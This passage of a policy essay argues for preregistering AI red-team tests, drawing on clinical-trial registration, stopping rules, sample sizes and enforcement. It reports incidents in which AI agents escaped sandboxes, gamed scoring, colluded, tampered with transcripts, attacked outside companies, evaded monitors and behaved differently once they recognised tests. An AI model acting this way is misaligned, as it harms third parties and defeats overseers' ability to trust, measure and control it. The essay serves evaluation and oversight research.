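The reason is that if the team shuffled the 40 failures into a random order, the last one would be new only if no other failure were of the same kind, which is true of six of the 40. Dividing six by the 2,000 attempts gives an estimated 0.3% chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure, so the team would expect to make about 333 more attempts before finding one. The team might commit in its plan to stopping when the estimate falls below 0.1%.

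Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this estimate into software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species they have missed. He ran a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on. He also warned that they apply only to what the tester can find. If red teamers write only in English, a low estimate doesn't apply to attacks in Zulu.

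The estimate works best when the testing method stays the same, but good attackers learn as they go. Böhme's fuzzer did too, by keeping inputs that had reached new code and building on them. Ten minutes into a test of image software, his method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's code by the fifteenth minute, but it reached 83.3%. A red team could see a similar jump when someone discovers a new trick and everyone starts trying variations on it.

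This error is dangerous because it makes testers stop too soon. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimates substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer adapts. An engineer who relied on them would be "vastly misled", and might need a campaign many times longer to reach the intended level of safety. They developed corrected estimates for fuzzers, but not for people talking to an AI model.

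Good-Turing can also err in the other direction. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented example in which a single run reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The estimate rises to about 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They propose counting the runs that reach code seen only once, instead of counting the pieces of code. In their tests, someone using the old estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. Red teams could have the same problem, since one long conversation can reveal several kinds of failure. They could likewise count the conversations that contain a kind of failure seen only once.

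Software tools can automatically detect which path an input took through a program, but people have to decide whether two harmful responses are of the same kind. If the developer merges the six failures seen once into two broad categories, no category has appeared only once and the estimate drops to zero. The plan therefore has to define the categories beforehand.

The estimate is also useless when testers find no failures, because it is zero whether they have made five attempts or 5,000. Böhme avoids this by counting every new path through the program, whether or not it leads to a bug, but red teams have no obvious equivalent. A rule based on new failures is therefore best suited to exploratory work on a model with known weaknesses, and should come with a minimum budget.

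### Retesting after a fix

When testers find a failure, the developer will usually fix the model and test it again. The count of attempts should then restart at zero, with the old results kept on the record, because attempts that found no failure in the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

Retesting until a round has no successful attacks is most misleading when the rounds are short. Suppose a fix does nothing, and attacks still succeed 1 time in 200. A developer that makes 50 attempts per round has a 95% chance of getting a round with no successes within two tries. With 600 attempts per round, the chance is about 10%.

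A developer could allow for this by dividing its permitted error among the rounds, as trials divide theirs among looks at the data. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024), which deals with tests that have no fixed end, explores a method that suits a developer who doesn't know how many fixes it will need. The developer gives half of the 5% to the first round, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%.

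A single round would need 598 clean attempts to rule out a success rate of 1 in 200. Under this scheme, the first round needs 736, the second 875 and the third 1,013. Each extra round needs about 138 more attempts than the one before, which is trivial for an automated attacker but not for a panel of experts. The scheme limits a developer whose fixes never work to at most a 5% chance of ever getting a clean round.

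The developer should also rerun the exact attack that succeeded. This shows whether the fix stopped that attack, but it can't replace a new search, because the fix may have blocked one wording and left similar ones effective.

Sometimes the test changes as well as the model. Before testing Fable 5.1 with its automated attacker, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven and upgraded one of the graders. It then reran the test on three earlier models so that readers could compare all four on the same version. Anthropic also disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs in previous system cards as having "thinking" mode off when it was on. A registry should keep mistaken results like these next to the corrections, so that people who relied on them can learn of the error.

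Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that companies are modifying those safeguards. A result therefore needs a date as well as a version number.

### The size of the budget

A registered stopping rule prevents a developer from ending a test during a lucky run of failed attacks, or at least makes it obvious when one does. It doesn't ensure that the test includes enough attempts, because a developer can register only 50 and still follow its plan.

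Real attackers may make far more attempts than that. In a November 2026 contest described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. A budget of ten testers could therefore produce very different results depending on who they are. Dziemian (2026) describes an earlier contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

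The attacker's preparation also matters, and an attempt count doesn't capture it. Gray Swan trained two automated attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios, one for longer and on more varied attacks. Each then made 200 attempts per scenario against Claude Sonnet 5 in its thinking mode, without the extra safeguards against prompt injection. The attacker with less training succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and the other in 19.5%. A registration should therefore describe how the developer prepared the attacker as well as the number of attempts. Willison (2026) made a similar point after 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed, writing that this number doesn't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

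Outsiders could set the budget instead. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that a company certifying software could set a maximum remaining risk and state that its guarantee covers only attackers with resources similar to or less than the tester's. AI has no such standard yet. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models.

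A standard could first specify the rarest weakness that a test should reliably find. Testers need about 30,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of finding a weakness that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing. At Trajectory Labs' pace with Fable 5.1, that would take around 340 hours.

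## Adaptive and exploratory testing compared with trials

Clinical trials are a useful template for registering red-team tests, but the two differ substantially. Red teamers often don't know what they are looking for, and the AI model may change during the test or detect that it is being tested. Some of these differences weaken the case for registration, while others only change what a developer should register.

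### One failure can be enough

A drug trial estimates an average effect. Doctors learn almost nothing from one patient who recovers after taking a drug, because some patients recover without it. A red team, by contrast, can sometimes learn what it needs from a single case. If a tester gets working instructions for a nerve agent out of a model, and a colleague gets them again in the same way, the model can supply those instructions, even if nobody predicted it and many earlier attempts failed.

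The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came across such a case in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. AISI had set out to measure hacking skill and hadn't registered a prediction about fake accounts, but that is no reason to dismiss the finding.

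Registration adds very little to a claim that a danger exists. It matters much more for claims that a danger is absent or rare, which developers would most like to make. Even a result like "nine of 43" is informative only if nobody left out other runs.

Medicine also relies on reports of individual cases, not just averages. US rules require a drug company to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about any serious, unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused, or within seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. This applies whether or not the trial's plan mentioned the reaction. Trials therefore combine a fixed question about benefit with open-ended monitoring for harm, and a registry for red-team tests could do the same.

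### Changing models and cheap reruns

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model often changes partway through testing. This affects only what developers should register, and filing a new entry for each version solves the problem.

A more serious difference is that a developer can rerun an automated attack overnight. Large drug trials take years and a great deal of money, so researchers seldom repeat them, and readers depend on the record of the original. The economists Lucas Coffman and Muriel Niederle (2015) argued in *Pre-Analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible* that replication is often a better remedy than pre-analysis plans. By their calculations, three to five replications correct even very inaccurate beliefs, including when some replicators are modestly biased or do poor work.

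This does weaken the case for registering tests that outsiders can repeat, such as a public set of prompts run on a public model. It matters much less before release, when outsiders usually can't rerun anything. Cheap reruns also make it easier to search for a flattering result, as Vaccaro argued, and expert panels are expensive to rerun.

### Models that recognise a test

Patients can respond strategically to a trial. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how some participants in early AIDS drug trials had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were getting the placebo, and some shared their drugs with each other. Even so, measuring a tumour doesn't change its size, whereas red teamers mostly measure behaviour, which can change if the model classifies the situation as a test.

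Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. The technical paper behind these figures, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

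A model that considers whether it is in a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, so readers can't use the 96% figure to judge how far to discount a clean result. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, the share of test transcripts where the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. It was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card includes little or no information on how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

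An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models tend to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is common, though, a developer could follow its registered plan and still get a clean result mainly because the model had recognised the test.

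A clean result from a model that recognises tests is weaker evidence of safety, even if the test was preregistered. The plan should therefore commit the developer to running the test both with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, and to publishing the difference in results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took a related approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but they also measured whether the models could tell the tests from real use, so readers can take that into account.

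The plan should also cover the opposite case, in which a model misbehaves and the developer says the model thought the situation wasn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse after the July incident by recreating the exercise with simulated people. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer that writes this rule into its plan can't later use the excuse to discard unfavourable runs.

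### The failure nobody was testing for

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI describes this as routine testing, meant to measure the hacking ability of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI would probably have registered the models, the tasks, each agent's budget and the main outcome, which is the share of flags captured. It might have added that no agent should leave its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it works in). It is much harder to imagine OpenAI registering what happened. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked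 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how a test of skill led agents to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts. Many of the tasks were impossible (roughly 30% to 40%, according to the benchmark's creators), and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't captured properly. So they tried to fake a proper capture, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

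The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they had already generated. OpenAI could therefore have registered the test, followed the plan exactly and still published a badly wrong measure of hacking ability. Preregistration stops a developer from changing the measure after seeing the result, but it doesn't ensure that the measure is valid.

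A similar incident happened at the AI Security Institute, which accidentally misconfigured one of its hacking tests and made it impossible to solve. The model being tested then wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

Red-team testing is more adaptive and exploratory than clinical trials, and this difference weakens the case for registration more than any other. Some of the most alarming evidence of 2026 came from tests designed to measure something else, and no plan would have produced it.

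A plan becomes useful again once the surprise has happened. In a post dated July 28, METR described questions that an independent investigation of such an incident could address. The next day, it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six had close counterparts in the post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Readers can compare the two lists and see that METR's investigation didn't cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training.

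OpenAI also chose the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. Those dates excluded the message boards that agents had been using since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. METR discloses all of this. Without the earlier post and the stated scope, readers would have had a much harder time noticing the gaps.

### The case against fixed plans

If a law required a registered plan for every safety test, staff would spend their time on tests that are easy to specify. A tester who noticed something strange would have to choose between following it up and finishing the registered campaign. Developers would know well in advance which results the public would see, and could train their models to do well on those tests, perhaps without intending to. The paperwork would also take time that testers may not have. OpenAI's agents went from the first message on their main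 board to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers in less than three days.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. She worries that people are rushing to verify and audit AI companies' safety claims before the companies have made any worth verifying. What the companies publish about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its training simply taught it to game the benchmark.

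She concludes that the field mostly needs far more and far better evidence, and that outside investigators should propose hypotheses, test them in many creative ways, and publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. On this view, the tests in a registry might measure the wrong things even if the registry records them perfectly.

Economists have had a similar argument. Banerjee and colleagues, who favour short registrations, warned that readers may start to discount anything outside the plan. Researchers might then leave interesting observations unexplored or unreported, and some experiments might never take place. Coffman and Niederle were also sceptical of detailed plans, but they liked the idea of a registry that lists every attempted project.

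Requiring developers to preregister every test would be a bad rule, as these critics argue, but a developer can register the tests it wants to present as confirmatory and label all others exploratory. A tester who gets a strange result can still follow it up the same day, and the developer will report in the system card how the team found it. If the result is a reproducible danger, it counts in full. The label only prevents the developer from presenting a clean exploratory result as a test that the model passed. The developer can still report that its team looked for a week and found nothing.

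Writing a plan first need not delay testing much, at least when the plan is short. METR's investigators agreed on their seven questions on July 29 and started work at OpenAI that evening.

Even with the label, managers will fund registered tests and neglect exploration if regulators and journalists ask only about registered results. As a partial remedy in economics, Banerjee and colleagues suggest reporting the plan's results in a separate document, so that people judge the paper on its own merits. A developer could likewise put its registered results in an appendix and use the body of the system card for whatever it thinks matters most. Banerjee and colleagues also allow that more detailed plans may be worthwhile when somebody involved in a study has a vested interest in it, as a company does when it tests its own product a few weeks before launch.

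Cotra's argument counts against registration most strongly for loss of control, where people still don't know what to measure and a precise criterion could give a false impression of rigour. It is much weaker for virology questions or hidden instructions in web pages, which developers already measure with counts and percentages. Registration also makes claims easier to verify, because a developer that has to write down a success criterion must make its claim less vague. Cotra also wants outsiders to be able to judge the evaluators, which is easier if they can see everything the evaluators tried.

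### Registering the campaign

Red teamers who adapt to each response can't register exact prompts, so a developer registers their procedure instead. For an automated attacker, the procedure includes what information it receives when the safeguards block a request and whether it can go back and try again. The attacker can take any action within those rules. The developer then counts each campaign as a success or failure, depending on whether it reached its goal.

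This makes the sample much smaller than it first appears. Anthropic ran eight campaigns with its automated attacker, each with up to 400 calls, which gives up to 3,200 calls but only eight results. If all eight campaigns had failed, the 95% upper bound on a campaign's success rate would have been about 31%. A developer that treated every call as a separate attack could wrongly report an upper bound of 0.09%, even though the calls in each campaign are connected steps in one attack.

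The plan also has to specify what attackers can carry over from one campaign to the next. Human testers become better attackers by learning as they go and telling each other what works, but ten testers who pool everything are closer to one large campaign than to ten separate ones. In the extreme example of ExploitGym, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs that were supposed to be separate, but about 1,200 of the agents ended up working together. A margin of error calculated as though those runs were independent would have been wrong. A developer should check that campaigns were separate before counting them as such.

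With this design, a developer can report in a system card that a specified attacker with a specified budget succeeded in, say, two of 60 campaigns, or succeeded less often against the new model than against the old one. The results can't support claims about attackers who have more skill or time, or who know a trick that nobody on the red team knew.

### From a surprise to a registered test

A developer can also explore freely first, then use fresh tests to confirm what it found. Suppose Anthropic has trained a successor to Mythos 5 and wants to say in the system card that the new model rarely attacks outsiders during hacking exercises.

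The exploratory work is already done. AISI found the behaviour by accident, and Järviniemi and colleagues then studied when it occurs. Nine failures in 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. It may well be towards the lower end, since people noticed this exercise because it went so badly.

Anthropic now has a specific claim to test, and could register the following plan:

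- **Failure:** a run counts as a failure if the model sends malicious code to anyone outside the network it was told to attack, uses their passwords or tries to deceive them. This applies even if its reasoning says that they are simulated.
- **Fresh scenarios:** the model gets one run in each of 124 new scenarios, which nobody used in the exploration or in training the new model. The outsiders are simulated and the environment has no connection to the internet.
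- **Success criterion:** the model passes if it fails in at most two of the 124 runs.
- **Positive control:** Mythos 5 goes through the same scenarios. If it fails in fewer than 13 of them (about 10%), the scenarios don't reproduce the original problem well enough, and a good result for the new model won't count.
- **Test recognition:** Anthropic repeats all the runs with a line saying that this is a test, and publishes both sets of results.

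If the new model's true failure rate were 5%, it would have just under a 5% chance of passing. A pass would therefore let Anthropic say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% in scenarios like these, provided the scenarios really differ from one another. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass about 87% of the time. Anthropic could support the same claim with 59 runs if it allowed no failures, but then the 1% model would pass only 55% of the time.

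Suppose the new model fails once and Mythos 5 fails 22 times. Anthropic can report both numbers in the system card, along with the registered limit and the date of the plan. It can't claim that the new model respects other people's property in general, because the test covers only the kind of failure that AISI happened to find. If the new model fails five times instead, Anthropic reports that too, and it needs new scenarios for the next attempt because it will have learned from the old ones.

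Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, so the same registered test would be worth running on those as well.

### Keeping every run

A developer can automatically record every run of every safety test and report the totals, without stating a hypothesis. This avoids the objection that preregistration narrows testing, because testers can explore wherever they like. It also prevents the simplest kind of selective reporting, because if a team runs ten batteries of prompts, the reported total includes all ten.

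In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude models might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which the models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found no further incidents of similar severity. Developers can therefore search very large records, but the first total they publish may be too low, and a request from an outsider can help reveal what they missed.

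The ExploitGym agents interfered with their own records by making the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' environments had reset. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. A developer therefore has to store the log where the model can't reach it, and should report how much of it is missing.

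Someone also has to read the transcripts. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, mostly to have AI agents analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read. The agents were often unreliable, and one left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. The AI Security Institute has a similar problem with its automated monitor for cheating, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

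A complete log also lets readers choose which denominator to use. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, according to 凤凰网, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its runs in the experiment. If refusals were about as common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs there. The 45% figure is more useful for judging how well the model can evade a monitor, and the 16% figure for judging how often it would do so when asked.

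A developer that keeps a complete log can report in its system card how many campaigns it ran, how many found harm and how many it dropped. It can't justifiably claim that the model passed, because nobody decided beforehand what would count as passing. It could also pad the total with thousands of weak attacks. Logs work best alongside registered tests, because an outsider can use them to check that the developer did no unregistered practice runs.

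### What adaptive trials can offer

Clinical trials can also be flexible. The FDA's 2019 guidance defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to a trial based on data from the people already in it. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, took the same approach in E20, a draft guideline published in June 2025. Researchers may plan to stop early, recruit more patients, drop a treatment that isn't working or concentrate on the patients who seem to benefit most, but they have to set the rules for these changes in advance. If they redesign the trial because of a surprising result halfway through, regulators won't treat it as an adaptive design.

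"Adaptive" therefore means something different in red teaming than in trials, because the attacker decides what to try next after every response. A study can combine both kinds of adaptation by letting attackers improvise within a campaign and using a registered rule to choose which campaigns come next.

The most useful idea to borrow from adaptive trials is probably dropping treatments partway through. Suppose a red team has five methods of attack. It runs 20 campaigns with each, then another 100 with whichever method succeeded most often. It then has spent 60% of its campaigns on the model's worst known weakness, instead of the 20% an equal split would give. The drawback is that the winning method will have done well partly by luck. If all five methods truly succeed 10% of the time, the best of them will succeed in about 18% of its first 20 campaigns on average. This makes the model look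 worse than it is, so the developer has a strong incentive to correct for it. The developer should estimate the success rate from the 100 new campaigns alone, or use a statistical correction that it registered in advance.

The FDA also wants the people who see interim comparisons between treatments to be separate from those running the trial. Red teamers have to see the model's responses, but someone outside the product team could apply the rule for choosing the next method. The graders don't need to know which method or model version produced a transcript.

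An adaptive design takes a statistician's time, because researchers often have to simulate it to find out how often it would lead to a wrong conclusion. It makes most sense for expert panels, where giving up on a hopeless line of attack after the first day saves a lot of money. With an automated attacker, it is usually simpler to explore first and then run a fixed test on fresh scenarios. Either way, the developer could report that the strongest of five methods, picked by a registered rule, succeeded in nine of 100 new campaigns, though an untested sixth method might do better.

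## Checking, enforcement and incentives

If a developer registers 40 red-team tests of a new model and then publishes a 200-page system card, someone has to check whether the card reports the results of all 40, and the developer needs a reason to report them. US experience with clinical trials suggests that checking is tedious but manageable, and that governments tend to neglect enforcement.

### Comparing a system card with the plans

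The checker starts with each plan as it stood before the first scored attempt, along with any later amendments. Goldacre and colleagues did much the same when they compared medical papers with registered outcomes. If researchers had edited a registry entry, they used the latest version from before the trial began. The checker then looks for each test in the system card and compares the model version, safeguards, number of attempts, grading, exclusions and success criterion with those in the plan. Each test goes into one of four groups:

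- **Reported as planned:** the card gives the registered result, and nothing important differs from the plan.
- **Declared change:** the card mentions a change and explains it.
- **Undeclared change:** the card gives a result, but the developer changed something without telling readers.
- **Not reported:** the card contains neither a result nor an explanation.

The checker also lists results in the card that match no plan. These are fine if the developer labels them as exploratory.

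The fraud test, for example, had 80 planned campaigns, and a model could give harmful help in at most three and still pass. If the card reports harmful help in three of 76 campaigns, the checker records an undeclared change, because harmful help in just one of the missing four would have made the model fail.

People make mistakes in this kind of work, so Goldacre and colleagues had one researcher extract the outcomes, another verify them, and a senior academic repeat the whole extraction with the team. They still twice recorded an outcome as missing when the paper had reported it in running text, in different words from the plan. A registry can mostly prevent this by numbering every test and requiring the developer to print the number next to the result. A simple program could then list the numbers that never appear in the card.

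Goldacre and colleagues also kept their letters factual, without speculating about motives or judging whether a change was a good idea. A checker of system cards should do the same, because "entry 31 has no result" is much harder to dispute than "the developer hid a failure". The developer should get the list before publication and have a few days to respond.

Some findings will be too sensitive to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. The public could see which group each test fell into, while only a government institute could see the sealed attack plans.

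Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial. At that rate, 40 tests would take 40 to 280 hours, and four people could finish in under two weeks even at the slow end. The work may well go faster, because the trials had about 14 registered outcomes each, more than many red-team tests would have, and a checker has to read the system card only once.

Software could do some of the checking. *RegCheck* (2026) describes an open-source tool that uses a language model to compare registrations with papers. Its developers built it because registrations often go unchecked, and because they doubt that ordinary commercial chatbots would give reproducible or confidential results. RegCheck can run entirely on the user's computer, which would suit secret plans. Its developers are still evaluating it, so for now a person should confirm every discrepancy it reports. It would also be unwise to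 check an AI developer's card with that developer's own model.

### What happened when US law required trial results

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. The government issued a clarifying rule that took effect in January 2017, and the first trials under that rule had to report a year later.

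DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 16, 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and at all for 64%. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. The US government did worst, reporting 31% of its own trials on time. Much of the problem therefore seems to be poor administration rather than concealment. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a few large, well-staffed companies are responsible for most of the important tests.

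Trial sponsors posted far more results as the deadline approached, so deadlines have an effect. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' overdue trials to stay unreported. A red-team result that is missing when the model is released may likewise never appear, so the deadline for reporting red-team results should be the release date.

More recent figures are somewhat better. By February 2024, sponsors had reported results for 77% of 20,855 covered trials, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. The two counts may cover different trials, so they don't show that reporting got worse.

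The FDA has rarely used its powers. It can send a sponsor a warning called a pre-notice, follow it with a formal notice of noncompliance, and then impose fines. According to the law firm McDermott's briefing *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices, and had never fined anyone. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* puts the current maximum fine at $15,107 a day.

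The FDA became more active in 2026. On March 30 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In October it sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The FDA has reasons for its restraint. In 2023, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) asked it to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The agency refused (FDA, 2024). It has to prove each violation, and the sponsor can demand a hearing and then appeal twice. Its staff must also read confidential documents to find out whether the law covers a trial, because no software can do this reliably. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) estimates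 that the law covers fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

Califf and colleagues, most of whom worked at the FDA, add that the warnings are very effective for the trials that receive them. This is plausible, since the agency had resolved all of its first five formal notices by December 2023. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of notices lists response letters in six of eight cases, dated roughly three and a half to ten months after the notice. But the FDA sent only 232 warnings in 13 years, and more than 3,000 trials appear to be overdue at once, so most sponsors had little reason to expect one.

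Patel (2021), in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting*, describes data reporting as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. AI developers are in a similar position. A developer gives its competitors an advantage if it is the only one to publish an embarrassing result, but it has much less to lose if it expects the others to publish too.

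Pressure from organizations other than the regulator helps a little. The National Institutes of Health, which funds many trials, has sent more than 300 letters about possible noncompliance since a critical audit in 2022, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. That is more than the FDA sent in 13 years, and a funder can also withhold money. UAEM contacted 39 sponsors with poor records, and their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though some got worse, according to its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*.

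An AI registry could avoid much of the FDA's trouble by making violations easy to prove. The developer would state in each entry whether the law covers the test, so nobody would have to work it out later from confidential files. Under US trial law, as DeVito and colleagues explain, sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so a trial that looks overdue because the sponsor entered the wrong date still breaks the law. This rule is worth copying because it would let the registry mark overdue tests automatically, without a hearing, and involve lawyers only in the fines.

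### What AI laws could carry

Several laws already require AI developers to tell someone about their safety tests. The table also includes a 2025 US Senate bill because it would go further.

| Rule | Who gets information about tests, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public, in a report when the model comes out. The state's Office of Emergency Services also gets regular summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models. | Up to $1 million per violation |
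| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California, with a new state office to oversee developers. | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | The EU AI Office, in a "model report" when the developer puts the model on the market. | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | The Department of Energy, before the developer may deploy the model. | At least $1 million a day |

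None of these rules requires a developer to file a test plan before testing. Regulators and the public get the results the developer chose to include, usually around the time of release, when it is too late to find out what the plan was.

California's SB 53 could support registration without amendment. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines when a company violates its own published safety framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer could therefore promise in its framework to register its tests, and the state could fine it for failing to do so. The same rule also gives developers a reason to promise very little, since a company can't easily violate a policy that says it "may consider" something. Stelling and colleagues found that many current commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them.

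New York's legislature came closer to requiring a usable record in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act under which developers had to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that made it more like California's law.

The European rules are probably the best fit. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, the model report describes the developer's evaluations and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one. The AI Office could ask for the test plans earlier and compare them with the report. But the full reports are confidential. If the plans were also confidential, outsiders couldn't make the comparison themselves, as Goldacre and colleagues did for clinical trials, and would have to rely on the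 AI Office. The Office should at least publish a list of the plans it has received and mark the ones without results.

The penalties also differ greatly in how much they deter. Suppose a developer that omits a test has a 10% chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine then deters it only if the omission is worth less than $100,000 to the company, which is far less than the cost of delaying a major model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million, which raises that threshold to €60 million. However, the FDA's record suggests that even a large fine doesn't deter companies if it is never imposed.

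California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An auditor with a legal right to see a company's records could check them against a registry with little extra work.

### Who should keep the registry

A regulator can punish a developer that leaves out a result, but it may not want to. A government that uses or builds AI models will also sometimes have to police itself, which the US government did badly with its own trials. Developers may write more cautious and less informative plans if they send them directly to the body that can fine them.

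Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have staff who can understand attack plans, and they have some experience of keeping such plans secret. Most of them depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, so they can't do much to a developer that stops filing plans. An institute that tests models itself would also keep the record of its own tests.

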